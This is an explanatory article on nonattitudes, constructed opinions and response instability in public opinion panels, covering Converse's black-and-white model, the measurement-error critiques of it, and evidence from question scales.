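# Nonattitudes and constructed opinions in public opinion research

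## What a survey answer is supposed to report

A nonattitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who has no opinion on it. A constructed opinion is one that a person forms when asked instead of retrieving it from memory. Researchers use both ideas to explain why many people give different answers when a survey asks them the same question twice, a finding that dates back to the panel surveys of the 1940s. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King 2026) puts the share at about one person in four for questions with two possible answers. The rival explanations differ on what these people thought, if anything, before the survey.

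Suppose Anna fills in an online survey in March and ticks "support" for a charge on cars entering the centre of her city. In June she sees the same question and ticks "oppose". Any of these five explanations would produce the same data. She may have changed her mind, perhaps because the council has since announced the price. She may have misread the question one of the two times. She may have mixed feelings, and have been thinking of clean air in March and the cost of driving to work in June. She may have guessed. Or she may never have had an opinion about the charge and ticked a box because the survey offered one.

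An attitude is a person's lasting favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, and an opinion is its expression on a particular question. Anna's dislike of traffic is an attitude, while "I support the charge" is an opinion. The psychologists Eagly and Chaiken similarly distinguish an inner tendency to evaluate from the responses that express it. A preference is a ranking of options, so Anna may dislike both the charge and a rise in bus fares and still prefer the charge. Not every psychologist includes "lasting" in the definition of an attitude. *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter by Tormala and Rucker (2025), defines it as a person's general evaluation of a target, which leaves open whether the evaluation exists between occasions.

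### Stored and worked-out opinions

In what psychologists sometimes call the file-drawer model, people answer a survey question by retrieving an opinion they have already formed. Anna, for example, would recall her earlier verdict on the charge. Tormala and Rucker explain why a mind might work this way. A stored summary spares people from reassessing everything each time they encounter it, and it can outlast its grounds, since people often forget the facts and experiences behind an attitude they still hold. If Anna answers this way, a switch from "support" to "oppose" means that she has replaced her verdict, that it was distorted when she retrieved or reported it, or that she had no stored verdict.

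On the other view, people work out their answers when asked. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that attitudes are judgments people form when they need them, from whatever comes to mind at that moment. He sees this as an advantage for the person judging, who needs an evaluation that fits the situation they have to act in, and as a problem only for an observer who wants to predict that person's behaviour.

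Many people give the same answer every time, which seems hard to square with this second picture. Schwarz replies that a person who draws on the same information twice will reach the same judgment twice, and that some information comes to mind on almost every occasion, especially if the person has used it often. Different information can also lead to the same judgment if it supports the same side. Anna's neighbour might think of his asthma in March and of road accidents in June, and support the charge both times without having stored a judgment in between.

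Schwarz also points to experiments with measures of automatic reactions, which psychologists had hoped would bypass deliberation and reach the stored attitude. These measures also depended on the setting. In a 2001 study, Wittenbrink, Judd and Park found that participants' automatic responses to the same Black faces were more negative when the background was an urban street than when it was a church. Other researchers obtained automatic evaluations of objects that were new to the participants, who could have had no evaluation of them in memory. This is good evidence that people can evaluate on the spot, but weaker evidence that they always do. Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people store attitudes, or at least can, while constructing some of them anew. Schwarz concedes that no experiment will settle the matter, and he defends his view as the simpler explanation. Survey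 researchers therefore cannot prove whether a person had a stored opinion just by checking whether the answer stays the same when the question is repeated.

### The four steps of answering

Both views fit a standard account of how people answer survey questions. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, describe its four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and choosing a response.

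Anna reads a survey question: "Do you support or oppose a charge on cars entering the city centre?" She first has to decide what it means. If she is asked in March and again in June, and takes "cars" to mean commuters' cars the first time and her own the second, she has in effect answered two different questions. She then searches her memory, where she may find a smoky afternoon on the high street or a bus that never came, and weighs what she has found. If she already has an opinion, she can use it and skip most of this work. Finally, she has to choose one of the answers offered. If her view is "Yes, if residents are exempt", which isn't an option, she picks the closest one. Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, describe the middle of this process as "retrieving or constructing an answer". The dispute between the two pictures is about whether respondents retrieve their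 answers or construct them.

An answer can go wrong at any step. Smith and Stephenson's *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments on the 1972, 1973, 1974, and 1978 General Social Surveys* lists ways this can happen in a large American survey. Some questions ask about two things at once. Some people understand the words of a question but not the issue behind it, and give a substantive answer to hide their ignorance. Others are evenly split between two responses and flip what Smith and Stephenson call a "mental coin". In their example, a man whose real answer to a question about the ideal number of children is "five or six" says "five" because the interviewer needs a single number.

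The four steps describe a person who is trying to answer well, which not everyone does. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, finds the model still useful but wants to supplement it with two others. The first concerns motivation and describes how people satisfice, or settle for a passable answer to save effort. The second treats the interview as a conversation in which people take cues about what the questioner means. Schwarz uses the same idea when he notes that people interpret a question in light of the ones before it.

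In their catalogue, Smith and Stephenson assume that every question has a single correct answer for each person, and they define measurement error as a failure to record it. That assumption fits the file-drawer view. If Anna works out her answer afresh each time, it is less clear what the correct answer would be. Smith and Stephenson allow that an answer influenced by an earlier question might be right in that context, but they hold that researchers presumably want the answer Anna would give without that influence. Schwarz would doubt that such an answer exists, because Anna must always answer in some context.

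### Panels, waves and response instability

To find out how often people switch answers, researchers use a panel, a survey that questions the same people in repeated rounds called waves. The following invented figures are for 1,000 people who answer Anna's question in two waves.

| Invented figures | June: support | June: oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: support | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| March: oppose | 120 | 280 | 400 |
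| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Two ordinary polls of different people would have shown 60 percent support in both March and June, so opinion would have appeared stable. The panel shows that 240 of its 1,000 members switched, 120 in each direction. Response instability is the share of people who answer an identical question differently on two occasions, here 24 percent. Test-retest agreement is the share who give the same answer both times, here 76 percent.

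Researchers also use the correlation between the two waves, which measures how well people's first answers predict their second. It is 1 when the two answers match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it for a table like this, researchers multiply the two cells for people who gave the same answer both times, subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals: (480 × 280 − 120 × 120) / √(600 × 400 × 600 × 400) = 0.5.

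Chance alone produces much of the 76 percent agreement. If everyone had flipped a coin in both waves, half would have given the same answer twice, so Jenke and King treat 50 percent instability as the practical maximum. Instability in real surveys is about half that. In 53 online surveys that Jenke and King ran over three years, an average of 23.0 percent of people switched answers. For a 1948 panel study in Elmira, they could only estimate that between 11 and 33 percent of people changed their vote choice over a month, a range with a midpoint of 22 percent, because some people had left the panel.

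A table like the one above is compatible with very different accounts of what people think. Smith and Stephenson worked through a case in which 10 percent of people change their minds between waves and, independently, each wave records 10 percent of answers wrongly. People who changed their minds appear to have done so if both of their answers are recorded correctly or both are recorded wrongly. This happens 82 percent of the time, so they account for 8.2 percent of the sample as apparent switchers. People who did not change their minds appear to have done so if exactly one answer is recorded wrongly, which happens 18 percent of the time and adds another 16.2 percent. In total, 24.4 percent of the sample appears to have switched, and two thirds of these people never changed their minds.

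The invented table would also arise if nobody changed their opinion but about 14 percent of answers were recorded wrongly in each wave, or if 520 people had fixed opinions and the other 480 had none and flipped coins to answer, since half of those 480 would give different answers in the two waves. Matching answers may also be inaccurate, because someone who conceals an unpopular view in March may well conceal it again in June.

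### How long to wait before asking again

Researchers who want to measure instability, as opposed to change, have to choose a gap between the waves, and every choice has a drawback. Over a long gap, the council may announce a price and Anna may buy a car, so her new answer is a sincere report of a new opinion. Counting that as instability makes her look less stable than she is. Over a short gap, she may remember ticking "support" and tick it again to save trouble or to appear consistent, which makes her look more stable than she is.

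In *Memory Effects*, Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023) asked 1,858 members of a German online panel two questions about the environment, with answers on a scale from 0 to 10. About twenty minutes later, they asked people whether they remembered their answers and had them reproduce them. People gave the exact answer again in 61 percent of cases. Some would have done so without remembering, because they still held the same opinion or guessed well. Rettig and colleagues therefore compared people who claimed to remember, of whom 64 percent were correct, with those who did not, of whom 44 percent were correct. They take the 20-point gap as a rough estimate of the share of people whose answer to a repeated question could be influenced by memory of the first. This estimate may be too high, because people who had chosen an end of the scale were much more likely both to claim to remember and to be correct,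 and they may also have had firmer opinions to begin with.

Rettig and Struminskaya repeated the exercise in the same panel after four months. Respondents claimed to remember only 31 percent of their answers, and the gap in accuracy had shrunk to 7 points, 34 percent against 27. They consider the risk from memory low after four months or longer. Smith and Stephenson thought the effect was usually trivial after several weeks, while Duane Alwin, a specialist in survey reliability, proposed an interval of two years, by which time many people will have changed their minds for ordinary reasons.

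Respondents also drop out during the wait between interviews. Of the 4,294 people who took part in the first German wave, 3,928 took part in the one four months later. If the people who stay in a panel have more stable answers than those who leave, the survey will understate instability.

Jenke and King avoid the wait by asking the question twice within a single survey. Their usual question asks people to choose between two options, such as two candidates, each with a list of attributes, and people see several similar pairs before the original is repeated. They cite experiments by Clayton and colleagues in which none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice, and conclude that people do not remember. This seems to conflict with the German results because the two tests of memory differed. The German researchers showed people a plain question about, say, saving energy and asked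 outright whether they recalled their answer, whereas Clayton's respondents had to recognise one pair among many similar ones. Some of Clayton's respondents may also have noticed the repeat without mentioning it, though Jenke and King say that further tests of memory led them to the same conclusion. They also report that many ordinary questions give similar results within one survey if enough other questions come in between. The German evidence is the better guide to Anna's question, which is short and easy to recognise.

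### What depends on the answer

Polling assumes that respondents have opinions to measure. Suppose a poll finds 60 percent support for the charge. If everyone has an opinion and the survey records 14 percent of answers wrongly, true support is about 64 percent, because random errors move an uneven result towards an even split. If instead 48 percent of people are choosing at random between the two answers, then 69 percent of those who have an opinion support the charge, and nearly half the city has no view. The council would have reason to act differently in the two cases, but it cannot tell from the poll which one is true.

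Theories of representative government rest on the same assumption. Officials cannot follow the public's wishes on a matter if much of the public has no particular wishes about it. The political scientist Philip Converse made this worry famous in 1964. It also applies to an AI aggregator, a system that infers people's opinions from their answers, conversations or records and combines them into a collective result. Such a system might predict quite accurately which box Anna will tick and still be wrong to count her as a supporter of the charge.

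## Nonattitudes and Converse's panel evidence

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, concluded that "large portions of an electorate do not have meaningful beliefs" on issues that politicians had been fighting over for years. He thought many survey answers on these issues were nonattitudes, given by people who picked a side more or less by chance. He returned to the argument in several later papers, including one in 1970. Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviews these papers alongside the work of his critics.

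### Constraint

Constraint is the degree to which a person's position on one issue predicts their position on others. In Converse's example, someone who opposes the expansion of Social Security, the American state pension scheme, probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive taxes. Logic explains little of this, and Converse thought most constraint was social, with a few people putting positions together into packages and others learning which positions go together, often without learning why. People who pay little attention to politics don't learn the packages. Americans who wanted more government welfare services, for instance, also tended to be keener on cutting taxes.

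To measure constraint, Converse compared 1958 congressional candidates with a national sample of adults. He calculated how strongly answers on each issue were associated with answers on the others, using a coefficient that can be read like a correlation.

| Average association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
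| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on domestic issues predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than ordinary citizens' views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another. Some of the gap may come from the questions, which Smith points out often differed notably between the two groups. For example, the public heard a statement that the government should step in if Black people were not getting fair treatment in jobs and housing, while the candidates had to say whether they favoured a federal commission against discrimination in employment.

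Weak constraint doesn't show that people lack opinions. A voter might have firm views that fit together for reasons of her own, and a table of averages would not show this because her neighbours' views fit together differently. Converse saw a way to test this objection. If people had personal but meaningful sets of beliefs, each person should at least give the same answers when asked again.

### The panel of 1956, 1958 and 1960

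The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Each question was a statement that people could agree or disagree with, strongly or less strongly. One was that the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". Others concerned guaranteed jobs, federal money for schools, school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether the country should stay out of the world's problems.

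On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive waves, when ten would have by chance. Response instability was therefore about 35 percent over two years, compared with an average of 23 percent that Jenke and King found within single surveys on other questions. Smith puts the two-year correlations at 0.3 to 0.5. Converse guessed that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have held their positions, but he had no panel of politicians and inferred this from how closely their survey answers matched their votes. Smith considers the comparison weak for this reason.

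People's answers about which party they identified with were far more stable than their answers on any policy. Converse found this ironic, since parties exist to carry out policies and people might be expected to hold firmer views on the ends than the means. He attributed the difference to what each question was about. A party is a visible group that people can like or dislike without knowing much about it. Among the policy questions, those on policies affecting Black Americans, another visible group, had the most stable answers. Answers on foreign aid were much less stable, and answers on power and housing were the least stable.

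The size of the contrast depends on how one counts changes. The political scientists John Pierce and Douglas Rose later calculated that 39 percent of panel members moved between five categories of party identification from 1956 to 1958, for example from "strong" to "weak" Democrat. When they excluded people who called themselves independent in either year, only 5 percent had switched parties. The 5 percent figure is the fairer one to compare with the 35 percent who changed sides on a policy, although excluding independents also removes many of the people most likely to waver.

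### The black-and-white model

Converse explained these figures with what he called a "black and white" model, which assumes that nobody changes their mind. On any given issue, some people have a fixed opinion and report it every time, while everyone else answers at random.

Suppose that 1,000 people answer the question about the city-centre charge in two waves. Of these, 300 have fixed opinions, half on each side, and the other 700 toss a coin each time. About 175 of the coin-tossers will support the charge both times, 175 will oppose it both times, and 175 will switch in each direction.

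| Invented figures | Second wave: support | Second wave: oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave: support | 150 + 175 = 325 | 175 | 500 |
| First wave: oppose | 175 | 150 + 175 = 325 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In this example, 350 people change sides and 650 (65 percent) do not. More than half of those 650 answered at random and happened to give the same answer twice. The correlation between the first and second answers is (325 × 325 − 175 × 175) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 0.3, the same as the share of people with fixed opinions.

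The correlation stays at about 0.3 however long the gap between waves, because the 300 keep their opinions and the 700 toss their coins again each time. If people were gradually changing their minds, the correlation would fall as the gap grew. For example, if it were 0.3 from 1956 to 1958 and again from 1958 to 1960, and a person's chance of changing sides depended only on their current side, the correlation over the full four years would be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

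Converse found no such decline. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. This impressed him because no single process of people changing their minds could produce it. He could find only one other mixture of two processes that would, but it required some people to deliberately switch sides in every wave, and he dismissed it as nonsensical. Smith adds that the overall split of opinion hardly moved, so if the switches had been real conversions, those in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

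The flat correlations are strong evidence against steady change, but they don't show that the people who switched had no opinions. The same pattern would appear if everyone had a lasting opinion and the questions measured it badly, as Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson later argued.

### Testing the people who changed sides

Under the model, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must also be a coin-tosser, because people with fixed opinions never switch. The correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should therefore be zero. In the example, the people who stayed on the same side are 300 people with fixed opinions and 350 coin-tossers who gave the same answer twice by chance, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be 300/650, or about 0.46.

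Converse first tested the model on the question about power and housing, which he thought most likely to fit it. The question was abstract enough that many people would have no view, and those who did have one were unlikely to have changed it, since little happened in those years to challenge it. On other questions, the crisis over school desegregation in Little Rock and reports of waste in foreign aid could have changed minds. The model predicted correlations of 0 for those who had switched and 0.47 for those who had not. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

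The model fitted the other questions less well. In one example Converse gives, it would predict a pair of correlations of 0 and 0.47, but the actual correlations were 0.07 and 0.35. He suggested that a small "third force" of people had genuinely changed their minds on these issues, but acknowledged that he had no decisive way to test this. The model did very well on the one question he had picked as most likely to fit, and his case for applying it to the others rests largely on analogy.

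A different population could also have passed the test. Suppose that 500 people say "support" 77 percent of the time and another 500 say it 23 percent of the time, with each answer independent of the last. Someone in the first group is as likely to go from support to oppose (0.77 × 0.23) as from oppose to support (0.23 × 0.77). The same is true in the second group, so researchers can't use the direction of a person's switch to infer which way they lean or predict their next answer. The correlation is again zero among people who switched and about 0.46 among those who did not, and it is 0.3 overall between any two waves. Everyone in this population leans one way, but with three waves of a two-answer question, researchers can't distinguish it from 300 people with fixed opinions and 700 tossing coins.

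Converse also addressed the objection that the questions themselves caused the unstable answers. He went through the interviews to find people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted, then looked at how they had answered the survey question on it. Their answers were much more stable, almost as stable as party identification. The same wording therefore seemed to work well for people who cared about the subject. But interested people may also read questions more carefully, so the comparison doesn't fully separate having an opinion from being good at reporting one.

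### How many people had no opinion

Converse estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing. This does not mean that the other 80 percent answered at random, since most of them declined to take a side at least once. Pierce and Rose retraced the calculation for the roughly 1,100 people interviewed in all three waves. About 80 said every time that they had no opinion or did not know, and another 420 said so at least once. A further 140 answered "depends" at some point. That left about 460 who took a side in every wave, and Converse's model classed about 250 of these as having no opinion and slightly more than 200 as having one.

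Random answering therefore accounts for only about 250 of the nearly 900 people whom Converse counted as having no opinion. In a later paper, Converse distinguished these "hidden" nonattitudes from "self-confessed" ones, where people decline to take a side, but Smith notes that he otherwise treated the two groups alike. Some of the self-confessed cases are doubtful. A person who says "depends" may have thought about which utilities the government should run, and someone who had no opinion in 1956 may have formed one by 1960.

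### Pierce and Rose's objection

In their 1974 article on the panel, Pierce and Rose argued that Converse had confused an attitude with the answers people give. In Smith's account of their view, a person's underlying attitude stays much the same, while their answers scatter around it. Mood, company and recent events affect each answer, and the person can't state their exact position, nor can the question measure it. If Anna is slightly in favour of the charge, a bad morning on the bus may make her tick "oppose". Pierce and Rose built a statistical model on this idea and concluded that Converse had severely underestimated how many people had attitudes.

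In his reply, *Comment* (1974), Converse accused Pierce and Rose of misunderstanding both his test and their own figures. One of their tables gave a figure of 99 percent, which he thought readers would take for the squared correlation between people's actual answers to the power and housing question in two waves. The real squared correlation was about 10 percent. Pierce and Rose had also tried his model on other questions and found that it performed badly. Converse answered that nobody should apply the model to these questions, because it assumes that true attitudes have not changed, and on these issues they had. He added that in earlier drafts they had suspected him of hiding a poor fit by reducing the answers to "agree" and "disagree". He had in fact kept strong and weak answers apart in the crucial test.

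His second point protects the model, but if the model applies only where nobody has changed their mind, it can't be used to estimate how common nonattitudes are on most of the issues that politicians argue about. Smith criticizes both sides. He accepts the distinction between attitudes and answers, but he thinks Pierce and Rose were wrong to treat every fluctuation as scatter around a stable attitude just because some could be. Once they had defined attitudes as stable and answers as variable, no amount of switching could count as evidence that someone had no attitude.

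### Adding people who change their minds

Converse's "third force" remained a guess until someone built it into a model. Hill and Kriesi, in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001), did this with a Swiss panel about policies to reduce pollution from cars. The survey had four waves between December 1993 and autumn 1995 and covered six policies, including speed limits, car-free zones and a tax on carbon dioxide. For each policy, Hill and Kriesi divided people into three groups:

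- Opinion holders stay on the same side in all four waves, though they may move between strong and mild answers.
- Durable changers switch exactly once, either to the other side or from "no opinion" to a side, and then stay there.
- Vacillating changers may give any sequence of answers, and each answer is independent of the one before.

Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, so the model estimates how likely a member of each group is to give that person's answers. Someone who answers support, oppose, support, oppose must be a vacillating changer, but someone who answers support, support, oppose, oppose may be vacillating or may have changed their mind for good. A fourth wave helps to distinguish the groups, because someone who answers by coin toss has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, but only a one in eight chance of doing so four times.

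Hill and Kriesi also relaxed Converse's assumption that people without fixed opinions are equally likely to take either side. They allowed vacillating changers to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing, then tested whether even odds fitted the data. In the project's main article, *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (2001), they report that this group's behaviour fits ambivalence better than random answering. They keep Converse's division between stable and unstable respondents but reject his view that the unstable ones have no attitudes.

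Hill and Kriesi also say that their results undermine the view that poor questions cause most instability, but their group definitions make this less convincing. An opinion holder who misreads the question once might answer support, oppose, support, support. The model has to treat this person as vacillating, because opinion holders never switch sides and durable changers switch only once. The sample also shrank from 1,062 people in the first two waves to 669 who answered in all four, although Hill and Kriesi report similar conclusions when they handled the missing answers in other ways. Finally, the Swiss were publicly debating these policies at the time, and their answers were fairly stable, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.64. More people might have had no view on a remote question like the one about power and housing.

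### Ignorance, indifference, ambivalence and moderation

Smith complains that Converse never made clear how little belief must lie behind an answer for it to count as a nonattitude. Converse's descriptions range from "no belief at all" to "hastily fabricated affective judgments", and a hasty judgment may still be sincere. Smith suspects that there is no sharp line between attitudes and nonattitudes. Four other states of mind are easy to confuse with having no opinion, and a follow-up question would help distinguish each one.

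People can be ignorant of a subject and still have an opinion on it. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96 percent of Americans had a view on how important it was to balance the federal budget, while 25 percent did not know whether the budget was balanced and another 8 percent wrongly thought it was. Smith takes such gaps as a sign that some people are guessing at their opinions. But a driver who has hated every toll he has paid would oppose the city-centre charge in every wave, even if he had no idea what it would cost. A factual question would reveal his ignorance, but only repeating the opinion question would show that his view is firm.

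Indifference is closer to a nonattitude, because an indifferent person favours neither side. Suppose a retired woman has read the council's plan, never drives, rarely visits the centre, and has decided that the charge makes no difference to her. If the survey offers only "support" and "oppose", she has to pick one, and her answer is as much a nonattitude as that of someone who has never heard of the plan. If it also offers "I don't mind either way", she will choose that every time, accurately reporting what she thinks.

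An ambivalent person has reasons on both sides. A father whose daughter has asthma may want cleaner air but also need to drive to work, and his answers may switch as often as if he were tossing a coin. Converse proposed a way to distinguish ambivalence from having no opinion. If the question becomes slightly easier or harder to agree with, for example because the council halves the charge, the father should lean towards one side, while someone with no opinion should keep answering at random. Converse didn't run this test. He thought it absurd that the power and housing question would leave some people quite certain and everyone else perfectly torn. But the population with 77 and 23 percent leanings shows that people don't have to be perfectly torn to produce his results.

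A stable moderate opinion can look unstable in a survey. A shopkeeper who would accept a charge of two euros at rush hour and nothing at other times is almost evenly split between "support" and "oppose". Pierce and Rose argued that someone like this may switch answers whenever the wording or his mood shifts a little. Asking him how much drivers should pay, and at what times, would distinguish him from people who answer at random, because he would name about the same sum in March and in June.

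## Measurement error as the rival explanation

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the panel Converse had used and concluded that vague questions caused nearly all the inconsistency. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, analysed the same panel with other methods and also found that people's underlying positions were highly stable.

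Like Pierce and Rose, Achen and Erikson assume that people's answers scatter around lasting positions, and they blame vague questions for the scatter. If the scatter is random and independent from wave to wave, researchers can estimate its size and then calculate how closely people's positions would match over time if the survey recorded them perfectly. Achen and Erikson found that the match would be close.

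Converse's question about leaving electric power and housing to private business shows this vagueness. Someone who wants public power stations and private landlords could agree or disagree, depending on which half of the statement they have in mind that day. The answer options are vague too, since people aren't told how firmly they must agree to "strongly" agree. Achen pointed out that Converse himself had to revise the questions for politicians, who found the simple wording hard to answer.

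### Separating error from change

As in Converse's test, a third wave can separate real change from random error. The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into formulas in 1969.

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects stable differences between people. Suppose it is the same in every wave. Write r12 for the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2, and s12 for stability, the correlation between people's true positions in those waves. Then:

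- r12 = reliability × s12
- r23 = reliability × s23
- r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

The last line includes the changes over both intervals but no extra error, because it still compares only two answers. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third leaves reliability, and dividing the third line by the second leaves s12:

- reliability = r12 × r23 / r13
- stability from wave 1 to wave 2 = r13 / r23

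| r12 and r23 | r13 | Reliability | Stability from wave 1 to wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Converse's panel resembles the top row, where all three correlations are equal. Reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4 and stability is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, so 60 percent of the variation in answers is error and nobody's position has moved relative to anyone else's. In the bottom row, there is no measurement error and all of the instability is real change.

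Erikson used a related method, assuming that the amount of error stays the same across waves but allowing reliability to vary. His estimates of stability, averaged over the issues, were 0.87 for one two-year interval and 0.97 for the other, which gives 0.87 × 0.97 = 0.84 over the full four years. The raw correlations had been between 0.3 and 0.5. Even at that rate of stability, Erikson calculated, people's positions would correlate at only about 0.25 over 32 years.

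Random error also weakens the correlations between issues, and Converse had used weak correlations as evidence of low constraint. If two questions each have a reliability of 0.4 and the answers correlate at 0.2, the positions behind them correlate at 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. After this correction, Achen found fairly high correlations between issues. He also ruled out the explanation that some people agree with every statement they hear. The two pairs of questions with the highest corrected correlations were on civil rights and foreign policy. To give liberal answers to both civil rights questions, people had to agree with one and disagree with the other.

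### What the formulas assume

These results depend on several assumptions about error and change:

- Errors in different waves are unrelated. If Anna wrongly takes "cars" to include buses in every wave, the formulas count her repeated mistake as part of a stable opinion.
- Errors don't depend on a person's position.
- Reliability, or in Erikson's method the amount of error, is the same in every wave.
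- Where people move next depends only on where they stand now. If a scandal turns people against foreign aid in 1958 and they have forgotten it by 1960, the formulas count this real but temporary change as error.

Achen thought the data probably violated the assumption that errors are unrelated to people's positions, because people who strongly agree can only err towards the middle of the scale. He repeated the analysis with three answer categories instead of five, which should have made the problem worse, and got nearly the same results.

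An unusually unreliable middle wave could also hide real change. Suppose that reliability was 0.5 in 1956 and 1960 but only 0.4 in 1958, when there was no presidential election to make people think about politics. Suppose also that people's true positions correlated at 0.89 over each two-year interval, or about 0.8 over four years. The correlations between neighbouring waves would be √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.89, or about 0.4, and the four-year correlation would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The formulas would then give perfect stability. Erikson checked for this by predicting people's answers from their age, race, religion, education, occupation and region. More error in 1958 should have made that year's answers harder to predict, but they were the easiest to predict.

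*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that minor violations of the assumed pattern of change can heavily bias this type of model's estimates, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. For instance, if r13 happened to be 0.44 in a sample where r12 and r23 were both 0.4, the estimated stability would be 1.1, which is impossible.

### People without opinions can look stable

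Even if every assumption holds, the formulas can't show that people have opinions. In the earlier example of Converse's model, 300 people had fixed opinions, 700 tossed coins, and every correlation was 0.3. The formulas give a reliability of 0.3 and a stability of 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, although 70 percent of these people have no opinion.

The measurement-error formulas treat a person's true position as the average of the answers they would give if asked the same question over and over. For someone who answers by tossing a coin, that average is always halfway between "support" and "oppose". Erikson acknowledged that everyone has a position on this definition, so "nonattitude" is technically a misnomer. The high stability that he and Achen found is therefore compatible with Converse's account as well as their own.

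If vague questions are to blame, an informed person's answers should vary about as much as anyone else's, whereas if missing opinions are to blame, the variation should be concentrated among people who pay little attention to politics. Achen estimated how much each person's answers varied and found only slight differences across the population. Erikson found that error tended to be slightly higher among politically sophisticated people than among unsophisticated ones. These comparisons favour the measurement account, but three answers per person allow only a rough estimate of how much anyone's answers vary.

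Erikson also looked at people who had been inconsistent on two related issues. If they had been answering at random, their answers on one issue should have been unrelated to their answers on the other. For the five pairs of issues that were most closely related among consistent people, the inconsistent people's answers were also related in the expected direction. The average association was 0.32, where 0 means none and 1 is the maximum. The groups contained only thirty to sixty people and the results were erratic, but they suggest that at least some of those who switched sides had leanings.

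Erikson left open the possibility that people give stable answers on the particular issues that interest them, even if general political sophistication makes no difference to stability. A measure of general sophistication would then fail to identify the people with firm opinions on any given issue.

### Averaging many questions

Researchers can also reduce error by averaging a person's answers to several questions, which requires only two survey waves. Suppose answers to one question have a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from differences in opinion and 6 from random scatter. If nobody changes their mind, the correlation between waves is 4/10 = 0.4. When researchers average four questions about the same underlying opinion, the variance from opinion stays at 4, but the scatter partly cancels, and its variance falls to 6/4 = 1.5. The correlation rises to 4/5.5 = 0.73. With 25 questions, it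 would be 0.94.

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used scales of more than 20 questions to measure opinions in American panels. They concluded that stable opinions are widespread, at least on broad areas of policy such as the economy. The correlations for people with high and low political knowledge differed by only 0.15 on average. They could take this as a sign that most of the instability came from the questions.

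Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), reexamined one of these scales, a set of 25 economic questions that the American National Election Studies asked in both 1992 and 1996. They divided people into fifths by general political knowledge and calculated the correlation between scores in the two years for scales of different lengths.

| Questions averaged | Least informed fifth | Middle fifth | Best informed fifth |
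|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Averaging made answers more stable in every group, but the gap in stability between the best and least informed grew from 0.27 to 0.34. In the same series of surveys, a single question about party identification typically has a stability correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Freeder and colleagues find it implausible that measurement error alone would make one question about parties as stable as 25 questions about policy.

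Their main objection is that averaging removes randomness whatever its source. In the example above, perhaps only 2 of the 6 units of scatter came from vague wording, and the other 4 came from people whose feelings about economic policy changed from day to day. Averaging 25 questions would shrink both parts, and the correlation would still rise to 0.94. They quote John Zaller, a political scientist who explains unstable answers by people's mixed feelings, complaining that this kind of correction "simply corrects for all of it, regardless of cause". The three-wave formulas have the same weakness. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Theory of Survey Response*, cite evidence from panels with three and five waves that almost all instability is random, but that evidence doesn't show whether the randomness is in the questions or in the opinions.

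An average also measures something different from an opinion on a single policy. Someone might reliably average left of centre across 25 economic questions without a settled view on any of them. Her average would be enough to predict which party she is likely to prefer, but a council would learn little from it about whether she supports a particular charge.

### Knowing what goes with what

Freeder and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared the wrong groups, because general political knowledge is a poor guide to whether people know "what goes with what", Converse's phrase for which policy positions belong together on the left and on the right. To measure that knowledge, they used surveys that asked people to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. A person passed the test on an issue by placing the more left-wing party or candidate to the left of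 the other in both waves. People who placed both at the same point, or said they didn't know, failed.

In the American panel of 1972–76, the economic scale had four questions, on higher taxes for the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and economic aid to minorities. Averaging them raised the correlation over time from 0.43 to 0.61. The scale's correlation differed little by general political knowledge, ranging from 0.57 in the least informed fifth to 0.67 in the best informed. Knowledge of the candidates' positions made a much larger difference.

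| Issues with candidates placed correctly | Share of people | Correlation, 1972 to 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.88 |

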